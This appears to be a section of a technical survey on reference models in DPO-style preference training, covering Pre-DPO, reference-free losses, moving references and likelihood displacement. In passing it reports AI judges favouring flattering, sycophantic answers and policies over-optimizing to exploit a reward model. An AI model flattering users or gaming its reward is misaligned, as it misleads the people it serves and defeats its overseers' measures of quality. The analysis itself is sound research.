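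Mistral-v0.2 is the same size as the model it helped to train and scores slightly higher on this benchmark, so a developer who wanted only a high score there could have used Mistral-v0.2 directly.

### Training twice with Pre-DPO

*Pre-DPO*, from April 2025, avoids the need for an outside model. The method has three steps:

1. Train the SFT model on the preference data in the ordinary way, with DPO or with SimPO, which uses no reference.
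2. Freeze the result and make it the reference. The paper calls it a guiding reference model.
3. Go back to the original SFT model and train it with DPO on the same data, measured against the guide.

In the second run, the pairs no longer all start with a weight of 0.5, as they do in ordinary DPO. The starting weight of a pair is

$$\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_{\mathrm{guide}} - \Delta_{\mathrm{SFT}})\big),$$

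where $\Delta_{\mathrm{guide}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ are the margins of the guide and the SFT model. The difference between them is the amount by which the first run widened the margin on that pair. With beta at 0.05, a pair whose margin rose by 40 in the first run starts the second with a weight of 0.88. A pair whose margin fell by 20 starts with 0.27. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs that the first run learned easily, and gives less weight to pairs that are hard or that conflict with the rest of the data.

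The experiments used two versions each of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B: the base model with added supervised fine-tuning, and the developer's instruction-tuned model. The experimenters trained the base versions on UltraFeedback. For the instruction-tuned versions, they sampled six responses per prompt from the model itself and used a reward model to pick the best and the worst. They tuned beta and the learning rate for every method. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

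| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO with the DPO model as guide | SimPO | Pre-DPO with the SimPO model as guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The second run beat its reference model in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. On Arena-Hard the average gain was 2.6 points, with one small loss. Several of the gains are within the benchmark's noise, but their consistency is more convincing than any single gain. They also show that imitation cannot fully explain why a better reference helps, at least when the reference was trained from the same SFT model.

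Pre-DPO needs two training runs, so the paper also tests whether the extra training explains the gain. Two passes of ordinary DPO over the data scored 11.0 with the Llama base model and 35.2 with the instruction-tuned one, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 for Pre-DPO. As with the borrowed references, Pre-DPO's best beta was usually larger than ordinary DPO's. For the Qwen base model, it rose from 0.005 to 0.2.

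The evidence that reweighting causes the improvement is weaker. The paper reports higher weights at the end of training under Pre-DPO than under DPO, and takes this as a sign that the model uses the data better. But a guide with wide margins raises every weight in the formula, whether or not the right pairs gain most. HyPO also beats DPO, although it shifts weight in nearly the opposite direction, towards pairs that the reference ranks wrongly. Pre-DPO also changes the margin at which each pair's gradient fades. Shuffling the guide's margins among the pairs could separate the two effects. If the gain remained, it would not depend on which pairs the guide favoured.

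### Should the reference have seen the preference data?

A reference model trained on the same preference pairs has an advantage that an outside model normally lacks, but it may also have overfitted them. Kim and colleagues measured how much such training can change the average margin of SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model. On UltraFeedback, the SFT version's average margin was −38.60. After preference training on a different dataset it was −25.10, and after training on UltraFeedback itself it was +84.35. They warn against borrowing open models as references because those models' training data is often unknown and may include the developer's own preference pairs.

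At those averages, the gap between the guide and the SFT model would be about 123. With beta at 0.1, most pairs would then start with a weight above 0.999, so the guide would do little to weight some pairs more heavily than others.

However, Kim and colleagues did not train a model against the overfitted reference, and *Pre-DPO* found the opposite of what their warning implies. Its split-data experiment used a Qwen2.5-3B model and two random halves of UltraFeedback.

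| Preference data | DPO with the SFT reference | Guide trained on the same half | Guide trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half A | 11.6 | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Half B | 13.9 | 14.1 | 13.8 |

The reference model that had seen the data led by only 1.0 and 0.3 points, and on half B neither reference model made much difference. This shows that training a reference model on the same pairs need not do harm, but it is weak evidence that doing so helps.

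Kim and colleagues' stepwise DPO (sDPO) avoids this overlap by splitting the data into stages. The model from one stage is both the starting point and the reference for the next, which uses new data. On SOLAR, with the easier dataset first, this raised the average test score to 74.31, compared with 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the data at once. When they split the data at random, the score was 72.56. The random version also had a preference-trained reference in its second stage, so a better reference alone cannot explain the gain. The order of the data seems to have mattered more.

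### Choosing the SFT checkpoint

Most developers save several checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and use one as both the starting point and the reference, rather than borrowing a reference or training one specially. They usually choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which gives the highest average log-probability to held-out example answers.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Select Before Use* that this choice often fails and that the checkpoint substantially affects the final result. They attribute the failure to a conflict between the two training stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers, but preference training requires it to tell better answers from worse ones.

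A checkpoint can have a lower validation loss than another and still be worse at separating good answers from bad ones. Suppose one checkpoint gives both a good answer and a bad answer a log-probability of −100, and another gives the good answer −105 and the bad one −115. The first has the lower validation loss, because that loss is computed only on the good answer. But it makes the two answers equally likely, while the second makes the good answer about 22,000 times as likely as the bad one.

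An alternative, RewardRank, is a score that estimates how well a checkpoint agrees with the preference objective before preference training begins. Developers can compute it for each checkpoint without further training, so they don't have to run DPO from every candidate to choose one.

Li and colleagues report a relative increase of up to 67.6% over baselines in length-corrected win rate on the Zephyr recipe. A rise from 10% to 16.8% would be a relative increase of about that size. Liu and colleagues followed the same recipe and got a relative gain of 16% with Mistral-7B by lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01.

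The gain does not show that the selected checkpoint is a better reference, because changing the checkpoint also changes the starting point for training, as it did in Cha and Cho's distillation experiments. The new checkpoint might lead to better answers because its margins set a better optimum, because its weights are easier to improve, or because it already writes better answers before training.

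In reinforcement learning, the starting point can have a large effect of its own. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu used GRPO to train coding models taken from different stages of supervised fine-tuning, with three random seeds. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses as its baseline. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeded after reinforcement learning fell from 0.806 to 0.481 as the amount of fine-tuning increased. The checkpoints that scored highest before reinforcement learning tended to score lowest after it.

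Their explanation is that long fine-tuning can make a model's outputs less varied, so that nearly all the responses in a group get the same result. If a response passes with probability $p$, the expected variance of the advantages in a group of $g$ responses is $p(1-p)(g-1)/g$. This is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1, and the algorithm then has almost nothing to learn from. The problem would arise even without a reference model.

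DPO on a fixed dataset does not use fresh samples, so the same mechanism cannot explain the results of Li and colleagues. Separating the effect of the starting point from that of the reference in their setting would take four runs with two checkpoints, one chosen by validation loss and the other by RewardRank. Each checkpoint would be the starting point for two runs, one with itself as the reference and one with the other checkpoint. Each run would need its own search for beta, because the best value for Mistral-7B changed by a factor of 100 when Liu and colleagues replaced its SFT reference with Mistral-v0.2.

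## What happens when the reference model is removed or updated during training?

Choosing a better checkpoint still ties the policy to one fixed model. Developers can loosen that tie by removing the reference from the loss or updating it during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one reason to remove the reference, which is that holding a second model doubles memory use. That reason is weak for ordinary DPO, because developers can compute the reference margins in advance. A stronger reason is that a mediocre reference limits how good the optimal policy can be.

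### Removing the reference leaves a uniform one

Without its two reference terms, the DPO loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{free}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta)\big].$$

This is DPO with a reference margin of zero on every pair, the margin we would get from a reference that made all responses equally likely. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss corresponds to a different reinforcement learning objective:

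$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \beta H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The entropy $H$ is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. Suppose there are $N$ possible responses, and let $u$ be the uniform distribution that gives each a probability of $1/N$. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, u) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\big(N\, \pi(y \mid x)\big) = \log N - H(\pi).$$

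Since $\log N$ is a constant, adding $\beta H(\pi)$ to the reward has the same effect as subtracting $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, u)$. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, with no reference-model factor. Substituting it into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss above.

A uniform distribution over text is a strange reference for a language model because nearly all of its probability falls on gibberish. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible 100-token responses. If responses can have any length up to 100 tokens, more than 99.99% of them have exactly 100, because each extra token multiplies their number by 32,000. Training never gets close to the optimum for this uniform reference, since it starts from the SFT model and makes only a few passes over the data. But removing the reference model still changes the weight of each pair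 from the first step.

Take the earlier pair whose preferred response is five tokens longer, so that both margins start at about −5. DPO gives it a starting weight of 0.5. Without the reference, and with beta at 0.5, the weight is 0.92. If the preferred response is five tokens shorter, the weight is 0.08. The loss therefore pushes hardest on pairs in which people chose the longer response. (The total log-probability favours short responses as a score, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes dividing by length as a guard against short answers. Training to overcome that bias can produce long ones.)

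In Liu and colleagues' Mistral-7B runs, the model trained with the reference-free loss scored below tuned DPO, and its outputs were twice as long as DPO's and more than three times as long as the SFT model's. It also ranked more held-out pairs correctly, 69.7% compared with 60.5%.

The other alternative to DPO used the SFT model as a reference but did not give it the prompt, so the reference measured only how plausible a response was as text. This method's outputs were just 8% longer than DPO's, so a reference can apparently keep length under control even without the prompt.

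### How a uniform reference flattens preferences

In *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents*, Choi, Moon and colleagues (2026) train a small "student" agent to imitate a larger teacher. Both run inside a harness, the software that manages an agent's context, tools and feedback. At each step, the teacher picks one action with the harness's information and another without it, and a preference loss trains the student to favour the first. The loss uses no reference model, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference.

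Suppose the information makes no difference, so the teacher picks action A with probability 0.9 and action B with probability 0.1 either way. In 82% of cases the two picks are identical and the pair has no effect on training. In 9% the pair favours A over B, and in another 9% it favours B over A. If the actions are equally long and $d$ is the student's log-probability for A minus that for B, the expected loss is, up to a constant and a scaling of beta,

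$$0.09\,\big[-\log \sigma(\beta d) - \log \sigma(-\beta d)\big].$$

The loss is lowest at $d = 0$, so minimizing it moves the student towards choosing A and B equally often. If the reference instead gave the two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $d - \log 9$ would replace $d$, and the loss would be lowest when the student matched those probabilities. When labels are evenly split, training moves a policy back to its reference, which is uniform here.

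In chat data, the same pull should appear wherever raters are evenly divided between a common answer and a rare one. This could even help a model whose outputs have become too uniform, if the rare answer is as good as the common one.

The calculation covers only the preference loss. The full method also trains the student to imitate the teacher's responses, which pulls it back towards the teacher's probabilities, and scales the preference gradient to half the size of the imitation gradient. When Choi and colleagues added the teacher as a reference on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success on unfamiliar tasks was 56.0%, compared with 63.4% without a reference. They suggest that the teacher is a poor reference here because it has to score actions that follow the student's reasoning. However, a reference might do better with its own tuning, since they kept all other settings fixed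 and changing the weight of the preference loss alone moved the same score between 49.3% and 63.4%.

### What SimPO, ORPO and CPO use instead

Three methods from 2024 drop the reference but add other restraints. SimPO, by Meng and colleagues, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, $a(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / |y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and adds a target margin $\gamma$:

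$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w) - a(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\big].$$

Dividing log-probabilities by response length changes which uniform reference the loss implies. A reference that gives each of $V$ tokens a probability of $1/V$ has an average log-probability of $-\log V$ on every response. Its length-adjusted margin is zero on every pair, so neither response gains an advantage from its length alone. SimPO can still favour padding, because highly predictable tokens raise a response's average log-probability. For example, if a 20-token response averages −1, adding 20 tokens at −0.2 each raises its average to −0.6.

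Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive SimPO from the entropy objective but note that the length division and the target margin do not follow from it. They regard the target margin as a fixed substitute for the reference margin. As evidence, they show that reference margins stayed within a fairly narrow range during DPO training on Pythia 1B. But they plot batch averages, which hide the differences between pairs that a fixed margin cannot reproduce. They also describe the reference margin as typically negative, whereas SimPO's target margin is positive, so SimPO trains for more separation than DPO on a typical pair.

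Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Let $p(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$, a kind of average token probability. Its odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.5 has odds of 1 and a probability of 0.9 has odds of 9. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

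The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison. DPO can lower the probabilities of both responses, but the first term here works against a drop in the preferred response's probability. It also trains the model to copy whatever the preferred responses have in common, including their length and formatting.

Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which its developers applied to machine translation, adds a likelihood term to the plain reference-free loss:

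$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_\theta) + \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

According to *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025), CPO tends to penalize rejected responses too heavily when they are only slightly worse than the preferred ones. Its likelihood term supports only the preferred response, even when the rejected one is nearly as good.

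The likelihood term can also hurt performance. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, separated ORPO's likelihood and odds terms on Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback. The original one-stage version scored 14.8% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. A separate fine-tuning stage followed by the odds term alone scored 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. When they kept the likelihood term in the second stage, the score was 13.4%. The loss in the best version had no term to keep the model close to good text, so most of the restraint must have come from the SFT starting point and a low learning rate.

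### Comparisons with tuned DPO

The reference-free methods often did better in early comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most thorough of the later comparisons, trying at least six values of beta for each method and, in most cases, several learning rates. The table gives, in percent, the win rate for summarization against the dataset's own summaries and the average success rate on six mathematics tests.

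| Task and model | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.2 | 91.6 | 90.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2 | 28.9 | 29.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B | 32.8 | 31.5 | 32.8 |

The summarization scores are too close to tell apart with 500 examples. SimPO scores slightly lower in mathematics, but the gap is larger than the variation across four random seeds. No method was consistently best on chat benchmarks. ORPO did best overall with Llama 3.1 8B, and SimPO had the highest Arena-Hard score with Mistral-7B. *Pre-DPO* similarly describes SimPO as able to outperform DPO but less robust, because it has no reference model to constrain it.

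The tuned settings help explain why the chat results are so close. DPO's best beta on the chat data was between 0.003 and 0.01. With beta at 0.003, removing the reference changes a pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.54, even when the margin is −50. The chat comparisons are therefore between training with no reference and training with a very weak one. DPO's best beta for mathematics was 0.05 or 0.1, where the reference has more influence. SimPO's fixed margin also needed tuning, because the best ratio of $\gamma$ to beta was 0.8 for the smaller mathematics model and 0.05 for the larger.

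A reference seems to help most when the starting model has had little fine-tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of a 208,000-example chat dataset before preference training. With 1% to 5% of the data, DPO and a related method that also uses a reference did better than the other methods. They reused settings tuned on the full dataset, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage.

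Removing the reference is riskier when a model learns from its own samples. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts with reinforcement learning, using either the usual KL penalty or a length-adjusted entropy bonus. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where KL-penalized training works well, all three sizes over-optimized with the entropy bonus, exploiting the reward model at the expense of real quality. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not beat its SFT version even at learning rates 10 and 20 times lower. The smallest model improved at a lower rate, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus.

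Çağatan and Akgün explain that a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts, while the entropy bonus grows as the sampled responses become less likely. The bonus also pulls the policy towards a fixed point, the uniform reference, but that reference produces random text. Offline training may avoid the problem because it compares only the fluent responses in its dataset. The experiments cover one task, with one run per setting.

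### Updating the reference during training

The group behind the tuned comparison had earlier tried keeping the reference but letting it move. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed two rules. A soft update mixes the policy's parameters into the reference's at every training step, and a hard update copies the policy into the reference every $\tau$ steps:

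$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \alpha\, \theta + (1-\alpha)\, \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \quad \text{(soft)}, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{ref}} \leftarrow \theta \quad \text{(hard)}.$$

They call these trust-region methods, after optimization techniques that limit each step to the neighbourhood of the current point.

The formula for the optimal policy shows what updates can gain. If the rewards stay the same and each of $K$ rounds reaches its optimum before the reference changes, the final policy is

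$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the first reference. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, a reference that gave the best response a probability of 0.0001 limited the optimal policy to about 1%. With that policy as the new reference, a second round raises the figure to 42%, and a third raises it to 98%. A response that the reward overrates by mistake would climb just as fast. After each update, the penalty measures distance from a newer model, so no term in the loss pulls the policy back towards the SFT model.

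In this idealized case, $K$ rounds are equivalent to one round with beta divided by $K$. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that in practice a smaller beta is not enough. They trained Pythia 2.8B on helpfulness and harmlessness data at several betas and had GPT-4 grade the answers. When KL divergence from the SFT model was large, the versions with a moving reference scored higher than ordinary DPO at the same divergence. In one matched pair of runs, the version with a moving reference also gave both the preferred and the rejected responses higher probability than ordinary DPO did, so less probability had moved to text outside the dataset.

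They explain this through the gradient weight. Each hard update makes the two margins equal again, which resets every pair's weight to 0.5. Without updates, the weights shrink as the margins grow, which they suggest makes it hard for training to reverse an early fall in the probability of preferred responses. In a toy problem with nine possible sequences and one preference pair, DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the pair, while updating the reference moved it to the preferred sequence.

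The largest gains came on Llama-3-8B, with $\alpha$ at 0.8 and $\tau$ at 32. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Fixed reference | Soft update | Hard update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with fine-tuning | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-reference scores from the *SimPO* paper instead of retraining those models. Their later DPO run on Llama 3.1 8B reached 23.4% with a fixed reference. The model and fine-tuning data were slightly different, but better tuning could probably have narrowed the nine-point gap.

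Results on Pythia were mixed, with the moving reference beating ordinary DPO in eight of twelve comparisons across three model sizes, two datasets and both kinds of update. The best update interval was also much longer, at around 512 steps. At the listed batch size of 128, one pass over the summarization data takes about 573 steps, so the reference would have changed only once, about nine-tenths of the way through training. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, this setting still won 49.4% of comparisons and lost 41.0%. One late change seems unlikely to have had so large an effect, and with 500 examples the gap is only about two standard errors.

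Updating the reference model too often made results worse. With $\tau$ at 64, Pythia 2.8B won 29.6% of its dialogue comparisons with DPO and lost 51.0%. On Llama, training became unstable when $\tau$ was below 16 or $\alpha$ was 0.9. These limits are difficult to reconcile. A soft update with $\alpha$ at 0.8 already keeps the reference less than one step behind the policy on average, so by the formulas alone it should behave like a very frequent hard update.

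### Merging models from several rounds

Iterative DPO moves the reference between rounds of training. After each round the current policy writes new responses, a judge or reward model ranks them, and the policy becomes the next reference. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, argue that this passes mistakes from one round to the next. They instead build each new reference by averaging the parameters of the models produced so far:

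$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}} = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \alpha_t\, \theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t \alpha_t = 1.$$

The checkpoints stay frozen while training adjusts the weights $\alpha_t$, one per checkpoint. This step uses the reference-free loss, which is equivalent to using a uniform reference, to help choose the next actual reference model. Because training adjusts so few weights, this loss can do little damage to the model. An added entropy term stops the weights from concentrating on a single checkpoint.

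Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2 3B for three rounds on helpfulness data, swapping 10% of the preference labels to imitate annotation errors. GPT-4.1-nano compared the trained model's answers with the SFT model's. After the first round, which used the SFT model as its reference, the trained model's win rate was 56.8%.

| Reference for the next round | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous round's model | 61.5 | 59.7 |
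| Equal average of the models so far | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| Learned average | 62.9 | 68.4 |

On prompts from a different dataset, the third-round win rate was 51.1% with the previous model as reference and 58.7% with the learned average.

The advantage of learned weights over equal ones depends on the entropy setting. Other settings gave third-round scores from 63.0% to 67.1%, and Fu and Xue chose the best one using the same measure they report.

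They attribute the improvement mainly to less accumulated noise, but their tests support this only in part. With no swapped labels, ordinary iterative DPO improved in every round and reached 63.9%, while merging reached 70.8%, a lead of 6.9 points. The lead was 8.7 points with 10% of labels swapped and 5.7 points with 30%. Most of the benefit therefore does not depend on the added errors, although the reward model that ranks the responses also makes mistakes.

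Another possible explanation is that the average keeps part of the starting SFT model in every reference, which restores some of the pull toward it that ordinary iterative DPO loses. Repeating the experiment without the SFT model in the average would test this.

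## How do the paired responses shape what preference training learns?

The reference model affects how much each preference pair counts, but the pair sets the direction of the update. The rejected response acts as a baseline, so anything it shares with the chosen response cancels out. The model learns whatever differs between them, whether or not the labeller cared about it.

For one simple kind of data, we can make this exact. Suppose that for a given prompt the preferred responses come from a distribution $p_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $p_l$. If someone shows us two responses from a pair without the labels, the probability that $y_1$ is the preferred one is

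$$\frac{p_w(y_1)\,p_l(y_2)}{p_w(y_1)\,p_l(y_2) + p_w(y_2)\,p_l(y_1)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w(y_1)}{p_l(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_w(y_2)}{p_l(y_2)}\right).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward of $\log (p_w/p_l)$, so DPO's optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_w(y)}{p_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose 60% of preferred responses and 40% of rejected ones contain a bulleted list, and the two groups are otherwise alike. Training to the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of producing a list by $2.25^{1/\beta}$, which is about 3,300 when beta is 0.1. If 60% of both groups contain lists, the optimal model produces lists as often as the reference model does.

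*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) uses a relation of this kind to derive the ideal distribution for rejected responses. If the preferred responses are sampled from the reference, this distribution is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{-r(y)}$, rescaled to sum to one. It is the reference tilted towards low reward and otherwise unchanged, and real datasets seldom come close to it.

### Length, lists and flattery

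*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how five such confounds affect models that judge responses: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each confound, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, then rewrote the results to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

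Four reward models, all trained on the public preference collection Skywork, and three commercial models acting as judges also compared the pairs. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time. The commercial judges chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. For lists, the reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too.

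The training data also favored some of these features. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used a list, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the models amplify slight patterns in the data. Part of the amplification may come from the test. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% preference corresponds to a reward bonus of only 0.18. But if two answers differ only in jargon, a bonus of any size decides every comparison, so counting wins doesn't show how large the learned bonus is. Even a small bonus can matter once a policy trains against it. With beta at 0.1, a bonus of 0.18 makes a response about six times as likely relative to one without it,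 and a bonus of 0.64, which corresponds to a 65.5% preference, makes it about 600 times as likely.

To correct this, they changed the baseline, which is the rejected response in each pair. They took pairs in which neither response had the feature, asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on the preferred response paired with the altered one. They also mixed in ordinary examples to limit the shift in the data. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

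Although disagreement fell on average, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. Before training on the new pairs, the reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy somewhat less. The new pairs always put the feature in the rejected response, so they trained the models to penalize it, which was the wrong correction for lists and sycophancy. A developer who wants a model to ignore a feature would do better to include it equally often in preferred and rejected responses.

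### Why the preferred response can become less likely

Pairs whose two responses are too similar cause a different problem. DPO's loss falls whenever the gap between the two log-probabilities widens, even if both drop. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the drop in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement" and traces it to pairs whose responses the model represents similarly. Several groups had already reported the drop, but it was unclear where the lost probability went.

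Their simplest experiment trained small models to prefer "No" to "Never" as a one-token reply to a statement, using a single prompt per run. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

The cause is how a model scores tokens. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and its score (or logit) is the dot product of that vector with the final hidden state. To widen the gap between the scores of "No" and "Never", training moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors. This also changes every other token's score, by an amount that depends on how well its vector lines up with that difference.

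In a made-up example with two dimensions, the first could stand for negativity and the second for whatever "No" and "Yes" share as plain answers. "No" minus "Never" is then (−1, 1), and one step in that direction has these effects:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 80% | 13% |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.2% |
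| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 10% | 87% |

The step raised "No" from 8 times to 59 times as likely as "Never", which is the kind of change the loss is designed to produce. But both words are negative and "Never" is more negative, so the difference from "Never" to "No" points away from negativity.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's hidden states over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, then

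$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score, which measures how similar the model's hidden embeddings of the two responses are, and ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The edit distance between the two responses did not predict the effect.

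Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, and Razin and colleagues suspect that this often happens in ordinary chat training. It did not happen in their safety experiment, where they had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe request and trained it with DPO to prefer refusals. The model was already fairly safe, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the requests, and a separate reward model picked the winner. After training, the refusal rate on the unsafe requests had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. When both responses are refusals, the comparison cancels out some of what they share, including the refusal itself.

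Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the preferred response also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less. But low-scoring pairs tend to contain one refusal and one compliant answer, so training on them teaches refusal directly as well as avoiding displacement. Training on a random sample of such mixed pairs would show how much the score itself adds.

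### Later remedies for displacement

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for displacement. It proves that the DPO loss also follows from a version of the RLHF objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The optimum of that version cuts every response in the data to at most 37% ($1/e$) of its reference probability if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those inside it. Most prompts have only two responses in the data, so a better one almost certainly exists outside it.

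SquaredPO replaces the KL divergence with a penalty that is lowest when the policy and the reference agree. In practice, it divides each response's beta by the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference's. If a preferred response loses half its probability, its beta doubles, and the pull back towards the reference gets stronger.

One experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, using either DPO or SquaredPO, and compared each trained model with the original. After one pass over the data, DPO's win rate was 51.8% and SquaredPO's was 50.8%. After four passes, DPO's had dropped to 34.7%, while SquaredPO's was 51.0%. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. A win rate of 51% means the model had barely improved on its starting point, so the experiment shows little beyond protection against overtraining.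 The experiment used untuned settings for SquaredPO.

The older and simpler remedy for displacement is to keep a fine-tuning term for the preferred response. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a run with such a term ended with an average implicit reward of −14.2 for rejected responses, while the average for preferred responses stayed within 0.1 of zero. There was no run without the term, so displacement might not have occurred even without it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes much of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, which would make the problem more local than it appears from whole-response scores.

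Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, train on similar pairs without using the gradient of the loss. They try small random changes to the model's output layer, check whether each one makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combine the results into an update. A change that makes both responses less likely fails this test, but it would still lower DPO's loss if it widened the gap between them.

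### Learning from two weak responses

If a model learns from the difference between paired responses, the preferred response need not be good in absolute terms. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* using a countable feature, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Preferred response | Rejected response | Headings after training |
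|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning moved the model towards using three headings, while DPO pushed it far beyond anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. The pairs trained the model to use more headings but set no limit on how many. This is useful only when more of a property is always better, which isn't true of most properties.

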